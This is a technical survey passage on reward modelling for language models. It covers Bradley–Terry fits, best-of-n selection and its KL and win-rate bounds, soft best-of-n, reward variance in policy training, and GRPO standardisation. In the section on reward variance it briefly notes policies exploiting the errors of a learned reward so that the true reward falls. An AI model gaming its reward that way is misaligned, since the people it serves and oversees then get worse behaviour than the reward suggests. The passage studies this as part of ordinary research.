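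Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each 73% of the time. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit scores A 0.68 above B and B 0.68 above C. It predicts 66% for the adjacent pairs and 80% for A against C, so all three predictions are wrong. If annotators almost never see C, the gap between A and B rises to 1, although their preference between A and B has not changed.

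Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that this dependence is general. They consider unlimited data in which both responses come from a policy π. Setting the derivative of the average log-likelihood with respect to the reward of y to zero gives

actual average win rate of y against π = predicted average win rate of y against π.

The best fit therefore matches each response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular opponent. If it mispredicts how often A beats C, sampling C more often gives that error more weight in A's average. The actual and predicted averages then no longer match, so the rewards have to change. Munos and colleagues conclude that whenever the fitted model fails to reproduce the preferences, its reward gaps depend on the policy that produced the responses.

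Changing the sample can reverse the order as well. Adapting an example from their appendix, suppose there are equal numbers of three types of rater, who rank the responses A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Every rater is consistent, but two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The fitted rewards, centred on zero, approach these values as the remaining response becomes rare:

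| Responses that dominate the sample | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.35 | −0.35 |
| C and A | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| All three equally | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each response comes first in one sample and last in another.

When developers alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons, the policy's responses change from round to round. Munos and colleagues argue that the reward model then has to be relearned each time. They instead propose a pairwise model whose predictions, in the ideal case, don't depend on how the responses were sampled. Like other pairwise models, it doesn't define an energy.

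Pukdee and colleagues describe the same fit as a weighted approximation. Bradley–Terry training minimises the KL divergence between the actual and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. More data brings the model closer to this approximation but cannot improve the approximation itself. In a simulation with 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when preferences fitted the model and 6.6 points when they did not, even though the rewards approached the same target in both cases. They also find that drawing the preferred and rejected responses independently for each prompt guarantees a fit. Creating the preferred response by editing the rejected one breaks this independence and may produce preferences that no reward can match.

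### What shared features can recover

Sun and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, a reward model's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows. Its reward gaps also approach the true gaps over most of the feature space. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the true reward is a smooth function of known features of the prompt and response, and that very lopsided pairs are uncommon. It also assumes that the network has a suitable size and that training gets close to the lowest possible loss. It doesn't require any response to appear in more than one comparison.

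The convergence theorem does not conflict with the result of Munos and colleagues, which applies when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. But it gives little information about datasets of realistic size. Its error bound shrinks roughly as n to the power −(1+α)b/((1+α)b + d), where n is the number of comparisons, d is the length of the summary, b measures the smoothness of the reward, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how rare lopsided pairs are. With b = 2, α = 1 and d = 2,000, halving the bound takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as many comparisons. Real reward models learn much faster than this, presumably because only a few directions in the summary matter for quality, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

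Reward gaps are hardest to recover when one response is almost always preferred. Raising a probability from 50% to 51% changes the gap by 0.04, while raising it from 98% to 99% changes the gap by 0.70, so a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 becomes a large error in the gap. In the bound on the gap, the error in the probability p is divided by p(1−p), which is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 for a split of 99 to 1. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses with fairly similar rewards.

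That advice suits a developer who needs to know the sizes of the gaps between scores. Wide gaps make the order easier to learn because annotators make fewer mistakes and small errors in the scores don't reverse the ranking. Pukdee and colleagues tested this with 16 synthetic responses. They replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest gap as large as possible. Models trained on comparisons generated from the new scores ranked the responses more accurately, especially when data were scarce.

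### Linking the levels of different prompts

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be applied to responses to different prompts. If an annotator compares y₁, a response to prompt x₁, with y₂, a response to prompt x₂, the constants c(x₁) and c(x₂) no longer cancel, so the choice gives information about their difference. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant remains undetermined for the whole dataset.

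Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons on two Anthropic datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. They generated responses with six language models: Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. In the standard condition, simulated annotators compared two responses to the same prompt, while in the cross-prompt condition they compared two prompt–response pairs drawn at random from the dataset. Existing reward models simulated the annotators by assigning each response a gold reward and choosing the higher-reward response with probability σ(gap), where the gap is the difference between the two rewards, so close pairs produced more mistakes. The researchers trained each new reward model on 40,000 comparisons, then used it to pick the best of 500 responses to each test prompt.

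Cross-prompt training improved gold reward more than same-prompt training did, both for Bradley–Terry models and for two classifiers that look at one response at a time and predict whether it wins. To find out why, the team built two artificial datasets from ten scored responses per prompt. When the same-prompt pairs consisted of the two middle-ranked responses, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a great deal. When the pairs consisted of the best and worst responses, the advantage of cross-prompt training mostly disappeared. Random same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets have the same problem.

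Their explanation is that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in reward, so annotators pick the better one more often. If rewards for one prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, these simulated annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If average rewards also vary between prompts with variance 3, rewards in cross-prompt pairs have a total variance of 4, and the annotators label 77.8% of those pairs correctly.

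The experiment shows that cross-prompt labels can improve the ranking of responses to one prompt. It doesn't show that score levels become comparable across prompts, because best-of-500 selection only compares responses to the same prompt. Using simulated annotators also avoids the hardest part of cross-prompt labeling, which is that a person asked whether a good poem is better than a mediocre program may not have a stable answer. A gold reward model scores both responses, so it can always produce a label, but if it was trained only on same-prompt pairs, the difference in score level between prompts is arbitrary.

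Fang and colleagues fix the level with absolute labels instead. In addition to comparisons, each response in a second dataset gets two yes-or-no labels, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold t₁ and a high threshold t₂. If a response passes them with probabilities q₁ and q₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding Gaussian quantiles, then

s = (t₂ − t₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁.

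With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that passes the lower threshold 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has a mean reward of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it passes the lower threshold only 69% of the time and the higher one still 50%, its mean is still 1 but its standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds fix the zero and the unit of the reward scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for the Celsius scale.

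On four datasets with substantial disagreement between annotators, this method produced better reward models than the alternatives the team tested, and better results in best-of-n selection and policy training. But the levels are comparable across prompts only if raters apply the same thresholds to every prompt. Existing preference datasets mostly lack such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them from the scores of other reward models or language model judges. Any arbitrary differences between prompts in those scores carry over to the new rewards.

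## Best-of-n selection needs only the order

Comparisons don't determine the level of the scores, and the sizes of the gaps between scores depend on assumptions about the annotators. Neither problem affects best-of-n selection, because an order-preserving transformation of the scores changes neither the winner nor how often each possible response wins.

### Why the gaps drop out

Let y₁, …, yₙ be the candidates drawn from π₀ for prompt x, and let y_k be the winner, so r(x, y_k) ≥ r(x, y_j) for every j. If g is any strictly increasing function, then

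g(r(x, y_k)) ≥ g(r(x, y_j)) for every j,

so y_k still has the highest score. Equal scores stay equal and unequal scores stay unequal, so the ties are the same as before, and the same tie-breaking rule returns the same response.

The function g can differ between prompts, because best-of-n never compares responses to different prompts. A developer can add a constant for each prompt, double every reward or replace the rewards with their cubes, and users will see the same answers. (This isn't true of soft best-of-n, which picks a candidate at random with odds that depend on the reward gaps.) Best-of-n returns the candidate with the lowest energy. Dai and Du treat it as one of several procedures for minimising an energy, alongside searching over partial solutions and repeatedly refining one candidate. It may miss the minimum, because the lowest-energy response may not be among the n draws.

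To select the best candidate, a reward model only has to rank it first; the rest of the order doesn't matter. Eight candidates form 28 pairs, and the best candidate appears in only 7 of them. A reward model that ranks the best candidate first but reverses the other seven gets only those 7 pairs right and still selects the best candidate. If it swaps only the top two, it gets 27 pairs right but selects the second best. Accuracy on pairs is therefore an imperfect measure of how well a reward model selects.

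The developer doesn't know in advance which candidates will be drawn, and a reward model must order every pair correctly to choose correctly from every possible set. But when n is large, mistakes in ordering poor responses rarely change which response is selected. The selected response comes from the lower-scoring half of π₀'s responses only if all n draws do, which happens about once in 65,000 selections for n = 16.

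### The distribution of the selected response

Let F(y|x) be the quantile reward of y, which is the share of π₀'s responses to x that score no higher than y, and let F⁻(y|x) be the share that score strictly lower. All n draws score no higher than y with probability Fⁿ, and all n score lower than y with probability (F⁻)ⁿ. If no two responses have the same reward, y wins when the first of these events happens without the second, so

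π_BoN(y|x) = F(y|x)ⁿ − F⁻(y|x)ⁿ.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives this exact form. In the earlier example, A, B and C have reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Their quantile rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, whose fourth powers are 0.0625, 0.4096 and 1. The successive differences give the best-of-4 probabilities, which are 0.06 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.59 for C. Raising C's reward from 2 to 100 changes none of these probabilities, but under the KL-penalised policy π* at λ = 1 it would raise C's probability from 0.53 to almost 1.

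Most long responses are individually very unlikely. F and F⁻ then differ only by the small amount π₀(y|x), and the difference between their nth powers is close to that amount times the derivative of Fⁿ:

π_BoN(y|x) ≈ n π₀(y|x) F(y|x)^(n−1).

Since F^(n−1) equals exp((n−1) log F), this is a reward-tilted policy of the form π₀ exp(r/λ)/Z, with reward r = log F, temperature λ = 1/(n−1) and partition function Z = 1/n. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, point out that the choice of n sets the strength of an implicit KL penalty, with λ = 1/3 for best-of-4 and λ = 0.01 for best-of-101. The partition function is usually intractable, but here it is the same for every prompt. Whatever the rewards are, the quantile rewards of draws from π₀ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average of F^(n−1) is 1/n.

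So the distribution does depend on gaps, but these come from π₀, not from the annotators. The reward log F rises by 0.69 each time a response's quantile doubles, whether from 1% to 2% or from 50% to 100%. Sessa and colleagues observe that such a reward discourages bad responses more than it encourages excellent ones. They conjecture that this shape, together with the invariance, makes the policy less vulnerable to flaws in the reward model.

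The approximation is poor when individual responses have high probability. In the three-response example, tilting π₀ by log F at λ = 1/3 gives 15%, 37% and 48%, while the true best-of-n probabilities are 6%, 35% and 59%. Sessa and colleagues make the match exact by adding a correction of at most log n/(n−1) to the reward.

Best-of-n can also come close to the optimal policy for the untransformed reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this for an idealised model of long responses, when the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. It compares the two policies at a fixed KL divergence instead of a fixed λ, so doubling every reward changes neither. A KL divergence of 0.05 nats per token over 200 tokens totals 10 nats, which corresponds to about 22,000 candidates.

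### How far selection moves from the reference policy

The approximate formula also gives the KL divergence. The ratio of π_BoN to π₀ is n F^(n−1), so

KL(π_BoN ‖ π₀) = log n + (n−1) · (average of log F over selected responses).

The selected response has the highest of n quantiles drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that maximum averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore log n − (n−1)/n, which is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 5.2 nats at n = 500.

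Beirami and colleagues prove that this expression, which researchers had commonly used as an exact value, is only an upper bound. They give the example of a model with two equally likely responses. Even if best-of-n returned the better one every time, the divergence would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example, the true divergence is 0.56 nats at n = 4 and cannot exceed 1.61.

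The expression's error is at most 2n(n−1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. For n = 500, this guarantees an error below 0.01 nats when δ is below about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Long essays easily meet that condition, but short factual answers may not. Beirami and colleagues found that with Gemma 9B, the expression was already loose at around 20 candidates for prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" They propose an estimate that uses π₀'s probability for the selected response instead. Published comparisons that rely on the old expression overstate how far best-of-n moves from π₀, so if anything they make best-of-n look worse than it is.

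### Win rate for a given divergence

A policy's win rate against π₀ is the chance that its response scores higher than a fresh response from π₀, with ties counting as half. Comparing best-of-n with π₀ takes n + 1 draws from π₀: n candidates and one opponent. If there are no ties, each draw is equally likely to score highest, so the selected response wins with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues show that this too is an upper bound, because the selected response and the opponent can be the same. For best-of-4 the bound is 80%, and the actual win rate in the three-response example is 77%.

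Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, ask whether any other policy could win more often at the same divergence from π₀. A response with quantile reward F beats a fraction F of π₀'s responses, so a policy's win rate is the average of F over its own responses. Maximising it under a KL limit is ordinary KL-penalised training with F as the reward, and the solution is

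π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(c F(y|x))/Z, with Z = (eᶜ − 1)/c,

where c is the inverse of the temperature. The best achievable win rate is eᶜ/(eᶜ − 1) − 1/c, and the divergence is c times the win rate minus log Z. Choosing c to match the divergence of best-of-n gives the following comparison, in which every response is individually unlikely:

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
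|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 88.9% | 89.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

The shortfall is largest at n = 2, where it is still under one percentage point. Best-of-n uses log F where the optimal policy uses F, and both transformations preserve the order of the original reward.

Gui and colleagues choose win rate over average reward because they think preference data reveals only the order of the scores, so an average would depend on an arbitrary scale. Their view is stricter than the Bradley–Terry model, in which noisy choices also reveal the gaps between scores. They acknowledge that win rate is the wrong goal when rewards have a meaningful absolute scale, because it counts narrow and large wins equally.

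Best-of-n is nearly optimal for a given divergence, but another method can reach the same win rate with fewer draws on average. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with drawing responses until one exceeds a fixed reward threshold. If a share w of π₀'s responses pass, the threshold method takes 1/w draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − w/2 and a divergence of log(1/w). An 80% win rate takes 2.5 draws on average instead of the 4 needed by best-of-n, but the divergence is 0.92 nats instead of 0.64. The threshold method also needs more than the order of the rewards. Adding 10 to every reward for one prompt leaves best-of-n unchanged but could let every response past the threshold.

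Training a policy to imitate best-of-n avoids the repeated sampling, and this training can also use only the order of the responses. Sessa and colleagues estimate a response's quantile by counting how many responses in a small sample from π₀ score no higher, using 16 samples per prompt in one summarisation experiment. Gui and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the best and worst of eight responses to each prompt, as scored by an existing reward model. Imitating only the best responses brought marginal gains. Adding a loss that contrasts the best with the worst gave much higher win rates and changed response length little. Direct preference optimization and a related method reached comparable win rates but nearly doubled the average length.

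The optimality result counts wins using the same reward that selects the response. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, consider a learned reward that differs from the true one. They object to measuring its error by the squared difference between the two, because multiplying the learned reward by a positive constant changes that error but not the selection. They instead use the share of response pairs drawn from π₀ for which the two rewards give different winners, counting a pair as half when only one reward gives a tie.

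By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case guarantee on win rate possible for any method that only samples from π₀ and scores the samples. Too few draws miss good responses, but the possible harm from reward errors grows with n. An earlier analysis found best-of-n suboptimal, but it considered average true reward and measured reward errors by squared error. Sriraman and Block also prove that a low rate of ordering errors does not guarantee a high average reward. A response that π₀ produces once in a thousand tries hardly affects the share of misordered pairs, but if its true reward is enormous, misjudging it can greatly reduce the average reward.

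### Training a reward model for order alone

If selection needs only the order, a reward model may not need to be trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Sun and colleagues call a learned reward order-consistent if it ranks any two prompt–response pairs the same way the true reward does. This definition is stricter than best-of-n requires because it also covers pairs with different prompts.

Nobody observes the true reward, so in practice reward models are trained to agree with annotators. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators label a pair correctly at least half the time, and more often when the gap in true reward is wider. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with such labels also mostly agrees with the true order, but the conditions are strict. For example, if a model matches 99.75% of the labels and annotators have at least a 97.3% chance of labeling each pair correctly,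 the theorem guarantees the correct order on only 75% of pairs. The InstructGPT labelers were far less consistent than that, so the evidence for training on order has to come from experiments.

The team tested an ordinary classifier as the alternative. Each comparison becomes two separate examples, with the winner labeled 1 and the loser 0, and the classifier learns to predict the label from a single response. The reward is the classifier's logit, the logarithm of the predicted odds of winning. Unlike Bradley–Terry training, this method doesn't require a network that processes two responses together, so any standard classification algorithm will work.

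The three-response example shows why this can preserve the order. If opponents come from π₀ and annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula, A wins 35% of its comparisons, B wins 57% and C wins 76%, which correspond to logits of −0.60, 0.28 and 1.15. The gaps shrink from 1 to about 0.87 because the classifier learns the odds against a typical opponent rather than a particular one. The order stays the same because a response with a higher reward has a better chance against every opponent, and therefore a better chance on average.

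The experiments used the same language models, datasets and simulated annotators as the cross-prompt tests. They covered more than 12,000 runs, with three ways of choosing response pairs, six levels of annotation noise, four dataset sizes and five random seeds. In each setting, the researchers compared a small neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier built from decision trees. All three took fixed text embeddings as input, which made so many runs feasible. The measure was again the improvement in gold reward from best-of-500 selection.

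The classifiers generally did better than Bradley–Terry, and continued to do so as the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000. The simulated annotators' error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. Bradley–Terry did better below 10%, but its performance fell faster as errors became more common. Human data may often contain enough errors to favor the classifiers, since the InstructGPT agreement rate suggests that roughly 16% of labels go against the majority.

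Two of the methods used the same kind of network, so the architecture alone can't explain the difference. The Bradley–Terry loss trains a model to predict the probability of each choice as well as which response is preferred, which Sun and colleagues describe as a potentially harder problem. Their experiments don't test whether learning the probabilities is what hurts performance when labels are noisy.

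The team evaluated the reward models only with best-of-n. They chose it because it had outperformed PPO in earlier studies, needed no tuning, and avoided fine-tuning a separate language model for every setting. These reasons are sensible, but best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so distorted gaps between them don't affect which response it selects. A classifier that scores best on this test could still be a worse reward for KL-penalised training.

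### Ranking solutions to mathematics problems

*Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses the energy interpretation directly for selection. Its Energy Outcome Reward Model ranks chains of thought, the step-by-step solutions that language models write for mathematics problems. The approach starts from classifiers, whose logits can serve as negative energies, so a solution that looks more likely to be correct has lower energy. In the final design, a small Transformer with a single output, like that of an ordinary reward model, computes the energy directly.

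Training needs no human preferences. Each problem comes with several candidate solutions, which count as correct or incorrect according to the final answer alone. The loss for one problem is the reward-model loss in energy notation,

log(1 + exp(E(correct) − E(incorrect)))

averaged over every pairing of a correct solution with an incorrect one. Three correct and five incorrect solutions give 15 such pairs. A problem whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect provides no pairs, so training skips it. At test time, the system returns the candidate with the lowest energy.

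This task requires even less of the scores than ordinary best-of-n. Any correct solution will do, so the order among the correct solutions doesn't matter, and neither does the order among the incorrect ones. At least one correct solution must score below all the incorrect ones.

The evaluation used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by each base model and by the system that selects with the energy model:

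| Base model | GSM8K, base | GSM8K, with selection | MATH, base | MATH, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 75.6 | 2.5 | 21.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 91.0 | 12.9 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 84.2 | 36.2 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 90.7 | 28.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 | 92.8 | 63.4 | 65.8 |

Jiang and colleagues also list specialised mathematics models built on the same base models, and the energy model beats most of them. Exceptions include a version of Mistral called WizardMath, which reached 55.4% on MATH, and a version of DeepSeekMath trained with reinforcement learning, which reached 88.2% on GSM8K.

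The gains over the base models depend on the number and quality of the candidates as well as on the ranking, because selection can succeed only if at least one candidate is correct. Comparing these results with a random pick from the same candidates would show how much of the improvement comes from the energies.

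## When the size of the gaps matters: sampling, training and comparing policies

Best-of-n returns the same response after any order-preserving transformation of the rewards. But the gaps between rewards affect the result when a developer exponentiates rewards, averages them or adds several together. Sampling randomly, comparing policies, training a policy and pursuing several goals at once all involve at least one of these operations.

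### Sampling in proportion to the exponentiated reward

Soft best-of-n draws n candidates from π₀, as ordinary best-of-n does, but then picks one at random. It returns candidate yᵢ with probability

exp(r(x, yᵢ)/λ) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/λ),

where the sum covers the n candidates. A very small λ almost always selects the top candidate, as ordinary best-of-n does. A very large λ makes all the candidates equally likely, which is the same as sampling once from π₀.

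*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) derives the probability that the method returns a particular response y:

π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) · (average of 1/M),

where M is the mean of exp(r/λ) over y and n − 1 other draws from π₀. As n grows, M approaches Z(x), so the formula approaches that of π*, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, prove this limit for bounded rewards and note that the sampling temperature corresponds exactly to the weight of the KL penalty. A developer can therefore sample approximately from π* without training a policy or calculating Z(x).

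In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the probabilities are:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from π₀ | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Soft best-of-2 | 35% | 34% | 30% |
| Soft best-of-4 | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| Soft best-of-n, n → ∞ (π*) | 18% | 29% | 53% |
| Ordinary best-of-4 | 6% | 35% | 59% |

Soft best-of-2 at λ = 1 selects between two draws from π₀ with the same probabilities as Bradley–Terry annotators, because the two formulas are identical. Doubling every reward would change the three middle rows but not the first or the last.

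Small values of λ require many candidates. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling* proves that the KL divergence of π* from the method's actual distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 1, 28 candidates are enough to guarantee a divergence below 0.01 nats, but at λ = 0.1 the same guarantee needs about 550,000. This is because, when λ is small, π* concentrates on the highest-reward response, which the method can return only if it is among the candidates.

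Soft best-of-n can also achieve a higher average reward than ordinary best-of-n at the same divergence from π₀. In one example, three outputs have probabilities 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Ordinary best-of-n falls short of the highest average reward possible at its divergence until n is about 50, while soft best-of-n with a suitable λ stays close to it. This is consistent with the finding that best-of-n is nearly optimal for win rate, because average reward also depends on the size of each win.

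Random selection can also limit the damage from a flawed reward model. In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) bound how far soft best-of-n can move from π₀ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With 256 candidates and λ = 1, the divergence is at most 0.99 nats, compared with up to 4.55 for ordinary best-of-n. They tested both methods on safety prompts with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another language model to judge harmlessness. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n scored worse at large n, and soft best-of-n declined less. The differences were small, with scores roughly between 0.48 and 0.52. If the reward model ranks responses correctly, their bounds favor ordinary best-of-n.

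Aminian and colleagues converted all rewards to quantile rewards before selecting, so their version of soft best-of-n uses the gaps between quantiles instead of the original gaps. The quantile gaps depend only on the order of the scores and on π₀.

### Comparing two policies

The order of the rewards is enough to choose between two responses. But a policy produces many responses, and the order of their rewards may not show which policy is better.

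Suppose a steady policy always earns a reward of 1, while a variable policy earns 0 or 1.8 with equal probability. The steady policy has the higher average, 1 against 0.9. Exponentiating every reward preserves the order of the three rewards, but now the variable policy has the higher average, 3.5 against 2.7. This happens because the gap between 1 and 1.8 is smaller than the gap between 0 and 1 before exponentiation, but larger afterward.

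Ranking alone would be enough to compare the policies if one were at least as likely as the other to exceed every reward threshold. Here the steady policy is more likely to exceed 0.5, but the variable policy is more likely to exceed 1.5, so the comparison depends on how much each improvement is worth.

Comparing policies by win rate doesn't require choosing a reward scale. The steady policy beats the variable policy 50% of the time, and this holds under every order-preserving transformation of the rewards. But win rate doesn't measure the size of a win, so the policies would still tie if the variable policy's better response scored 100 instead of 1.8.

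Win rates between policies can also form a cycle even when every response has a fixed score. Munos and colleagues give an example with three policies, each of which picks one of three scores at random:

- The first policy scores 2, 4 or 9.
- The second policy scores 1, 6 or 8.
- The third policy scores 3, 5 or 7.

The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine. All three have an average score of 5.

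Measuring every policy against the same opponent removes the cycle, because each policy then has a single win rate, but the ranking still depends on the opponent. If the opponent always scores 0.5, the steady policy wins every time and the variable policy wins half the time. If the opponent always scores 1.5, the steady policy never wins and the variable policy still wins half the time.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, ask which evaluations follow from preference data alone. They require an evaluation to rise with the probability of being preferred, and to weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that the only evaluations that meet both conditions are averages of h(p), where p is the probability that the policy's response beats the opponent's and h is any strictly increasing function. If h(p) = p, the average is the ordinary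 win rate. If h(p) is the log-odds of p and the Bradley–Terry model holds, it is the policy's average reward minus the opponent's.

Choosing between win rate and average reward therefore means choosing how much more a near-certain win should count than a narrow one, which the data do not determine. The choice makes no difference when the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy can be any distribution with no KL penalty, because the best policy under every h is then to always give the highest-reward response. Real policies don't always give that response, so different choices of h can rank them differently.

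### Why an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

Algorithms such as PPO train a policy by following a policy gradient. They sample responses from the current policy, raise the probability of those that score above average and lower the probability of the others. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each response. Ignoring the KL penalty, the gradient for the logit of y is

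π(y|x) · [r(x, y) − average reward under π].

If all the responses the policy is likely to produce have nearly the same reward, every gradient is close to zero and the policy hardly changes. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of rewards by their variance over responses drawn from the current policy. This reward variance equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two independently drawn responses.

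We can add to the example a fourth response, D, that π₀ produces once in a million tries. One reward model gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, while another gives them 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 1. The order and range are the same, but the reward variance under π₀ is 0.068 for the first model and 0.00006 for the second, about a thousand times smaller. The second model uses almost its entire range to separate D from the responses that π₀ produces in practice.

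Razin and colleagues prove that raising the average reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand therefore raises this lower bound tenfold. The bound also applies to progress on the gold reward, however accurate the reward model is. A reward model that misorders almost every pair can train a policy faster than one that ranks every pair correctly, if it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others and the policy already produces that response reasonably often.

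These proofs assume exact gradients, and the comparison between accurate and inaccurate models also assumes a separate logit for each response. The team therefore tested the idea on real language models. They used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five new reward models on its preferences. The new models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy to be trained, a version of Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. A further reward function kept the gold reward's exact order but compressed its gaps. After putting all the rewards on a common scale, the team measured their variance and their accuracy on pairs of the policy's own responses:

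| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the gold reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), even training on the original gold reward improved the policy more slowly than training on a learned reward with higher variance. The learned rewards' advantage was temporary, because with longer training on them the gold reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the policy exploited their errors. Accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

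Across the five learned rewards and the compressed one, the gain in gold reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only six reward functions and one of them was built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance.

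A second experiment used public reward models and several starting policies. The best reward model differed between starting policies, because variance depends on which responses a policy tends to produce. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest gains in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward.

Benchmarks that rank reward models by accuracy alone are therefore better suited to best-of-n sampling, for which Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks perfectly is always optimal. Zhang and Ranganath also found that optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did.

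### Standardising rewards within a group

Rescaling the rewards can fix some of these problems. GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, samples a group of responses to one prompt and compares each reward with the rest of the group. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) gives the resulting score, called the advantage, as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.

GRPO subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's sampled responses from each reward, then divides by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor that multiplies them all. GRPO is therefore unaffected by the constant that preference data leave undetermined for each prompt, and by the assumed scale of annotator noise.

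Standardizing the rewards preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Cubing the rewards gives 0, 1 and 8, with advantages of −0.84, −0.56 and 1.40. The order is the same, but training now discourages the middle response, which it previously neither encouraged nor discouraged.

Groups of two are an exception. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that the advantages then depend only on which response has the higher reward. If the rewards differ, the response with the higher reward gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1.

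Standardising the rewards for each prompt restores gaps that are uniformly too small, since rewards of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 give the same advantages as 0, 1 and 2. If those small differences are errors in the reward model, the policy learns from them as strongly as it would from real differences. Standardisation also gives a prompt with trivial differences between responses as much influence as one with serious differences. With a fixed KL penalty, dividing rewards by a small standard deviation acts like lowering the temperature for that prompt.

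### Adding rewards for several goals

Developers often want responses that are both helpful and harmless, and the simplest method is to add together a separate reward for each goal. Dai and Du describe combining requirements in the same way by adding energies, and note that success depends on the relative scales of the components.

Even best-of-n needs meaningful gaps between scores when it selects by a sum of rewards, because changing one component's scores can reorder the totals even if it preserves that component's ranking. Suppose one response scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while another scores 0 and 1. The first has the higher total, 2 against 1. If we triple all the harmlessness scores, the responses keep the same order on harmlessness, but the second now has the higher total, 3 against 2.

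Standardising the total reward doesn't correct an imbalance between its components. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn symbolic music into programs, notes that the reward with the highest variance can dominate even when the developer gives substantial weight to the others. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes another problem, which occurs when one reward tends to rise as the other falls. Their sum may barely vary within a group, so dividing by its standard deviation turns noise into large advantages.

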